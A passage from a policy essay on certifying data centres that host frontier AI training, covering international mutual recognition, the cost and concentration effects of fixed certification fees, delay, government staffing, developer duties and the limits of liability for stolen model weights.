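The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products, is a partly encouraging precedent. About 30 countries recognise each other's certificates under it, but since 2014 that recognition has generally covered only fairly low levels of assurance. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves. Governments seem willing to trust foreign testing when a mistake would do little harm. A certificate for hosting frontier training would matter most at the tiers where they lack that trust, and the evidence at those tiers might include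 classified information about how spies break in.

Sovereignty rules create a different obstacle. An American assessor and a French one could both find a host's defences excellent, but if American investors own the host, it would still fail the ownership limits in France's SecNumCloud, and more testing wouldn't change that. The EU's newer proposals would make partial recognition easier because they treat technical security and foreign control separately. Each government could accept the other's findings on physical security, networks and staff, then decide for itself which owners and foreign laws it can tolerate.

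The Diffusion Rule took a less cooperative approach. Assessors recognised by an American programme would have inspected sites in other countries against American requirements. Companies from outside a favoured group of allies could have qualified only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and could have lost their status if either government ended it, even if their own security was good.

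The Atlantic Council recommends that the United States and Britain first align their rules for reporting flaws and incidents in cloud services, then bring in the EU. Certification could follow the same order, with governments sharing incident reports first and accepting each other's assessments later.

### Cost and concentration

Few published criticisms address compulsory certification of training hosts, probably because no government has proposed it in full. The nearest objections come from the dispute over chip exports. In Townhall, former congressman Todd Tiahrt recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export controls as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that new requirements for chips will likewise push customers towards Chinese suppliers. One of the bills he opposes would require security features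 that the Semiconductor Industry Association calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December that congressional leaders had nevertheless agreed to add this bill and two others to the annual defence act.

The comparison with satellites is imperfect. Export controls stop a company from selling to certain customers, whereas a certified host could sell to anyone the law allows, and some developers would pay more for better protection. But Tiahrt's argument does apply to cost, because foreign developers would have a reason to go elsewhere if certification made American hosting much more expensive. Heim and Egan support checks on cloud customers but oppose broad bans for much the same reason. Like Heim and colleagues, they want other countries to adopt similar rules.

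Inside the country, the fixed cost of a certificate would favour large providers. Suppose that a high-tier certificate costs $50 million a year in guards, vetting, testing and separate management systems, whatever the size of the site. At $2.50 per chip-hour, with every chip rented all year, it would take up these shares of revenue:

| Chips at the site | Yearly revenue | Share spent on the certificate |
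|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2,190 million | 2% |
| 20,000 | $438 million | 11% |
| 5,000 | $110 million | 46% |

The figures are invented, and some costs would be lower at a small site. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also spare the smallest providers, since 5,000 of the example chips would take about 19 months to reach it. This is why Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition. The provider with 20,000 chips would struggle most, because it can host a large run but has less revenue to cover the cost.

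Better security may require accepting some market concentration. The Atlantic Council warns that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may lack mature security operations, and that the shortage of chips tempts customers to put speed first. A certification rule is meant to exclude poorly defended newcomers, but doing so would leave developers with fewer hosts to choose from and make it harder for the authority to suspend those that remain. Public loans for security equipment, or a shared testing team that charges by the size of the site, would help capable smaller providers stay in the market.

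### Delay, false assurance and the state's own skills

Certification would delay training if developers had to wait for an assessment before each run, but certifying the site in advance avoids most of that delay. The Diffusion Rule gave BIS 30 days to decide complete applications from its most trusted group of companies, though it is unclear whether BIS could have met that deadline. Those companies also had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a data centre in a new location. A large data centre usually takes longer than that to build, so the notice period need not have delayed them.

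The risk of false assurance is harder to address, as FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High suggests. An authority might certify a host without knowing about flaws the provider had found but not disclosed. The Atlantic Council says that cloud companies don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without the customer's help, and that each company decides which ones are serious enough to announce. A law could require certified hosts to report all such flaws to the authority in confidence. Developers would still be wise to treat the certificate as a minimum.

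The government may also lack the people to run such a scheme. As of the Atlantic Council's March 2026 analysis, CISA had no confirmed director and had lost many staff. The government had also dissolved the board that investigated the 2023 theft of officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud. The choice of agency could be contentious too. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its remote-access rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

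The small number of hosts makes this objection less serious than it would be for an ordinary cloud scheme. Thirty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year. If ten hosts shared the bill, each would pay $1.2 million, or about five hours' rent on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint. It would be much harder to hire 30 people with the right skills and to keep them when the hosts offer higher pay.

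### Direct duties on developers, and liability

Another objection is that certification targets the wrong company. The developer holds the keys to the checkpoints, decides who can read them, and knows what the model can do. If a thief steals an engineer's login, even a perfectly secure data centre may not help. On this view, the law should order developers to protect their weights and let them choose their own hosts.

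This argument is right that the developer should bear the main duty, because it is the only company involved in every stage of the run. But the developer can't inspect everything it depends on. The Atlantic Council observes that even the most important AI developers can't make their infrastructure suppliers disclose security problems. A developer renting a cluster can't easily check the firmware of the management plane or the background of the provider's night staff, but an independent assessor with legal powers could. Heim and colleagues accordingly present duties on computing providers as an addition to duties on developers.

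For a developer that owns its data centre, the two approaches are nearly the same. The law could require the developer to keep its weights secure and make the certificate the proof that its building and machines are secure enough. Without outside inspection, a direct duty depends on the developer's own account of its security, which is roughly how SB 53 works now.

Liability would take a different approach by making companies pay for the harm that follows a theft. It has the advantage that no official needs to know which controls work best. Companies and their insurers have a reason to find out, and an insurer might demand inspections of its own. But the incentive is weak when the possible harm is much larger than the company. If q is the chance that a court holds the company responsible after a theft, H is the harm and A is what the company can pay, its expected bill is

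q × min(H, A)

Suppose a theft causes $25 billion of harm, the host can pay $3 billion, and the victims have a 20% chance of tracing the harm to the theft and winning. The host's expected payment is 0.2 × $3 billion = $600 million, or 2.4% of the harm. The chance of winning could be much lower if a foreign intelligence service took the weights, because the host might never notice the theft and the thief would not announce it.

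Liability law could support certification by letting a certified host that is sued offer its certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care. Full immunity would go too far, because the host would then have no financial reason to fix a weakness that the assessor missed.
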